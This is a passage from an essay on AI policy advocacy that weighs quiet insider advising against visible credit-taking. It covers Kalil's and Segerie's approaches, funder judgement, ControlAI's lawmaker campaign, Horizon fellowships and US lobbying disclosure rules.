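Segerie also suggests that more people choosing a career in AI policy consider working inside their own governments. Programmes such as Horizon and Talos have already placed a few people in important institutions. He thinks these jobs suit people who like working the way consultants do, by listening and making themselves useful on someone else's agenda.

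His advice on prestige comes closest to Kalil's rule. He says people should produce enough visible work to earn some standing, but no more, because beyond that point visibility has little to do with impact. He found that most of the likes on CeSIA's LinkedIn posts came from people in its own community, and that it had reached policymakers through the site only by direct message. He still thinks the public posts are worthwhile because they build the organisation's profile and help it recruit.

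## What the practice costs, and the replies

Segerie's advice to do only enough visible work to earn some standing is easier to follow for people who already have it. People who give away the credit for their work also lose a way to prove they did it. This can hurt their careers and funding, and it makes their advice harder for others to check.

### Careers

Wiblin asked Kalil whether it was bad for OSTP not to be seen taking credit. Kalil said it depends on the audience. Fewer people knew what he had accomplished than if he had given speeches, he said, but some definitely knew he was "the guy who actually did it". He described this to Wiblin and Harris as being "famous for 15 people", which he thought was fine if they were the right 15.

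The practice worked well for Kalil. When Robert Rubin, an investment banker, was hiring for Clinton's new National Economic Council, people from the campaign told him he had to hire Kalil. Rubin was sceptical until he interviewed Kalil. Later in Kalil's career, people who had worked with him on one project were more willing to join the next, because they had seen that things happened when he made something a priority.

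Newcomers don't have 15 people yet. Kalil met his first contacts by volunteering for the Dukakis campaign early, when there was less competition, and he chose it mainly because he lived near its Boston headquarters. He says he was lucky. People who can't afford to volunteer, or who live far from any capital, probably need a public record more than he did. Newcomers may also have little time to build a private reputation. Many jobs on Kalil's own team ended after about a year unless he got them renewed, so a junior member who gave away the credit had to hope that someone would tell the next employer who had done the work.

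Kalil also conceded that promoting other people's ideas would not help an academic career, because academics want to know what someone has contributed to the field. An academic can partly avoid this problem by publishing an idea before officials take it up. A minister can then take credit for the policy without reducing the academic's credit for the paper.

Some credit can also come later, through exit interviews like those Statecraft publishes. But these interviews come too late to help someone get promoted while still in government, and junior staff are less likely to be interviewed. Outside advisers such as Segerie have no obvious point at which they can speak freely, since they may want the same official's trust for years.

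### Funding

Segerie writes that CeSIA's website is a showcase designed to strengthen its credentials, and doesn't necessarily reflect its day-to-day work. He warns funders about legibility bias, the tendency to reward work they can see and check over work they can't, and suggests it may leave invisible work underfunded. He offers no figures for this, and his own organisation would benefit if funders agreed with him.

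The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025. That June, its director published a long criticism of how AI safety funders choose governance grants. The director had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where independent judges scored applications against published criteria. The AI safety funders sent the Center brief rejections with no scores. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that the group's lobbying record was better than it had first thought but still not strong enough, and that it had doubts about the group's political aptitude. The director could not tell how Open Philanthropy had judged the group's record or its aptitude.

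In reply to the director, one grantmaker worried that groups would game any explicit targets, for example by arranging hundreds of low-quality meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund did not believe that any functional fund had formal criteria, though the director found several foundations that do. Another grantmaker at the fund had once suggested estimating how much each project reduces the risk of catastrophe, but came to think this was too difficult and that funders mostly have to make their best guess. The director still thinks rough numbers would be better than none.

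But formal criteria might not help people who give away credit. The director suggests counting the meetings, papers, videos or laws that a grant produces per dollar. A private memo that a minister's adviser quietly turned into policy would score badly on most of these. Informal judgement could serve the memo's author better, as long as the funder knows whom to ask. One person who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to mainly deferring to "what DC people told me". This suits an adviser who is well known to the right 15 people, but it further disadvantages newcomers.

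An organisation could show funders its memos in confidence, so that they could see that the work was real and judge its quality.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

One reader of Segerie's account, who works closely with AI policy groups in France, argued that invisible work has no mechanism for correcting mistakes, because nobody criticises it, its failures don't show, and advisers don't lose public reputation for bad advice. The reader added that if one organisation gives bad advice to the few people who matter in the executive branch, they may stop listening to everyone else too, and the other organisations may never learn why.

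The same reader doubted that CeSIA had contributed much to the successes Segerie seemed to credit it with. Segerie replied that he had listed them to show that invisible work matters, and he edited his account to say that CeSIA was not in the vast majority of the rooms involved. He claims only a few results for CeSIA, including changes to the Hiroshima framework and part of a UNESCO draft on red lines, and says people can check them now or will be able to soon. The reader said this resolved most of the worry about credit, but not the worry about mistakes.

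On mistakes, Segerie answered that most of his account is about avoiding them by listening to officials before pressing a case, and that CeSIA takes advice from people who know politics well. This probably prevents some clumsy meetings, but it doesn't help much when an official likes advice that turns out to be wrong, because the official will keep asking for the adviser's help. The reader wanted insiders to explain their reasoning openly, so that officials trust them for being right and not for offering political cover. Advisers could also have an outside expert check a memo before they send it, if they can do this without revealing what the official asked.

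Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to CeSIA's use of citations in official documents as a measure of success. According to Segerie, Alfour argues that officials cite language they already found acceptable, so a citation may show that CeSIA has adapted to them rather than changed their minds. Segerie takes this objection seriously. But officials may not think of every idea they would accept. They might, for example, have been willing to ask AI companies about whistleblower protection but never have done so unless someone suggested it.

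### ControlAI's public campaign

ControlAI does much more of its work in public. Its staff brief lawmakers individually on the risk that superintelligent AI, meaning AI more powerful than any person, company or country, could cause human extinction. They then ask them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that 125 UK lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The campaign had taken 16 months and more than 160 meetings. It started with no parliamentary contacts and had about three staff working on UK politicians. Almost half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which is partly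 why they published their assessment for criticism. ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*.

Donors and critics can look up the signatories' names, which they can't do with a private memo. But getting signatures is far from changing policy. ControlAI first aimed to raise awareness and build a coalition, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and later argued for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill for such a ban, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

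Like the sponsors of California's SB 53, ControlAI lets politicians lead in public without hiding its own part. It drew up the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which adds that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* had already offered lawmakers a full draft bill to introduce. A caption in *Fortune*'s coverage of the campaign, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), described Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as "leading the charge".

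The campaign has had little access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, in official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. Segerie thinks that briefing parliament makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from the legislature and ordinary MPs can sometimes force the government to act. He also partly accepts a colleague's suggestion that insiders could not have made progress without public pressure. If so, some of the credit that insiders give to officials belongs to campaigners.

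### Accountability

The public can't properly judge advice if it doesn't know who gave it or who paid for it. Politico raised this problem in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

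Open Philanthropy had long focused on catastrophic risks from AI. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to put any profits into philanthropy. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards licensing rules that might protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

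Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

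Fortune (2023) went too far when it summarised the story as an organisation "covertly wielding influence", since Horizon's own website said where fellows worked and Politico used it as a source. It was harder to find out what the fellows did. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies. Congressional staff usually work anonymously and the member takes responsibility for the result, but taxpayers normally pay those staff.

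Politico also reported a clearer case of hidden authorship. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said he had shared a detailed AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients of one email to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said he did so because the proposal was not final. But if a senator had then adopted it, voters would have had no way of knowing where it came from.

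The fellowships have continued. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows work on.

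The programme was recruiting again in 2026, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised training, networking and a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. It gives some newcomers the network that Kalil's approach depends on.

Congress could reduce the problem by hiring more experts. In the 1990s, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on complex technologies. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute think tank said that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive but asked why Congress relied on them when it could hire people directly.

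Disclosure laws help only partly. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations and firms that employ lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports if they exceed certain spending thresholds. The reports list spending, the issues involved, and the agencies or houses of Congress the lobbyists contacted. They show, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent $26 million, according to Transformer. They do not name the individual officials contacted or include the advice the lobbyists gave.

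The law covers calls, emails and meetings with members of Congress, congressional staff, White House staff, and senior or political appointees elsewhere in the executive branch, if the aim is to influence policy for a client. It doesn't cover contacts with most career civil servants. It also doesn't count someone as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for a client. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt too, which means much of what Segerie does as a "useful assistant" could go unreported in Washington. The law doesn't treat congressional fellows as lobbyists for their funders either, because people doing the work of congressional staff count as the officials whom others lobby.

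Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings, so lgonza could count them. But there are no equivalent figures for meetings with MPs or ministers' special advisers, or for informal contacts.

### Unwelcome advice

An adviser who depends on an official's goodwill may stop telling the official things they don't want to hear. The reader who criticised Segerie's account argued that trusted advisers are under pressure not to raise new concerns, so they can end up slowing progress. Segerie acknowledges that an adviser could become a sycophant this way. His remedy, explaining the risks at some point, is easy to put off when the next meeting always seems to matter more. An adviser's silence about a danger is also harder for outsiders to notice than a public commentator's, because they don't see the adviser's memos.

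Kalil's White House colleagues trusted him more after he showed them the internet, which suggests that officials can reward people for bringing them something unfamiliar. But the internet was an opportunity, and he would probably have found it harder to win their trust with a warning that they should stop doing something.

Some funders share this worry. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the Center for AI Policy's director that the group might be trading the clarity and honesty of its message for political influence. The director denied it and cited three recent public articles that clearly stated the group's concern about human extinction. The manager did not respond directly to this evidence. An adviser who had written only private memos would have had no such evidence to offer.
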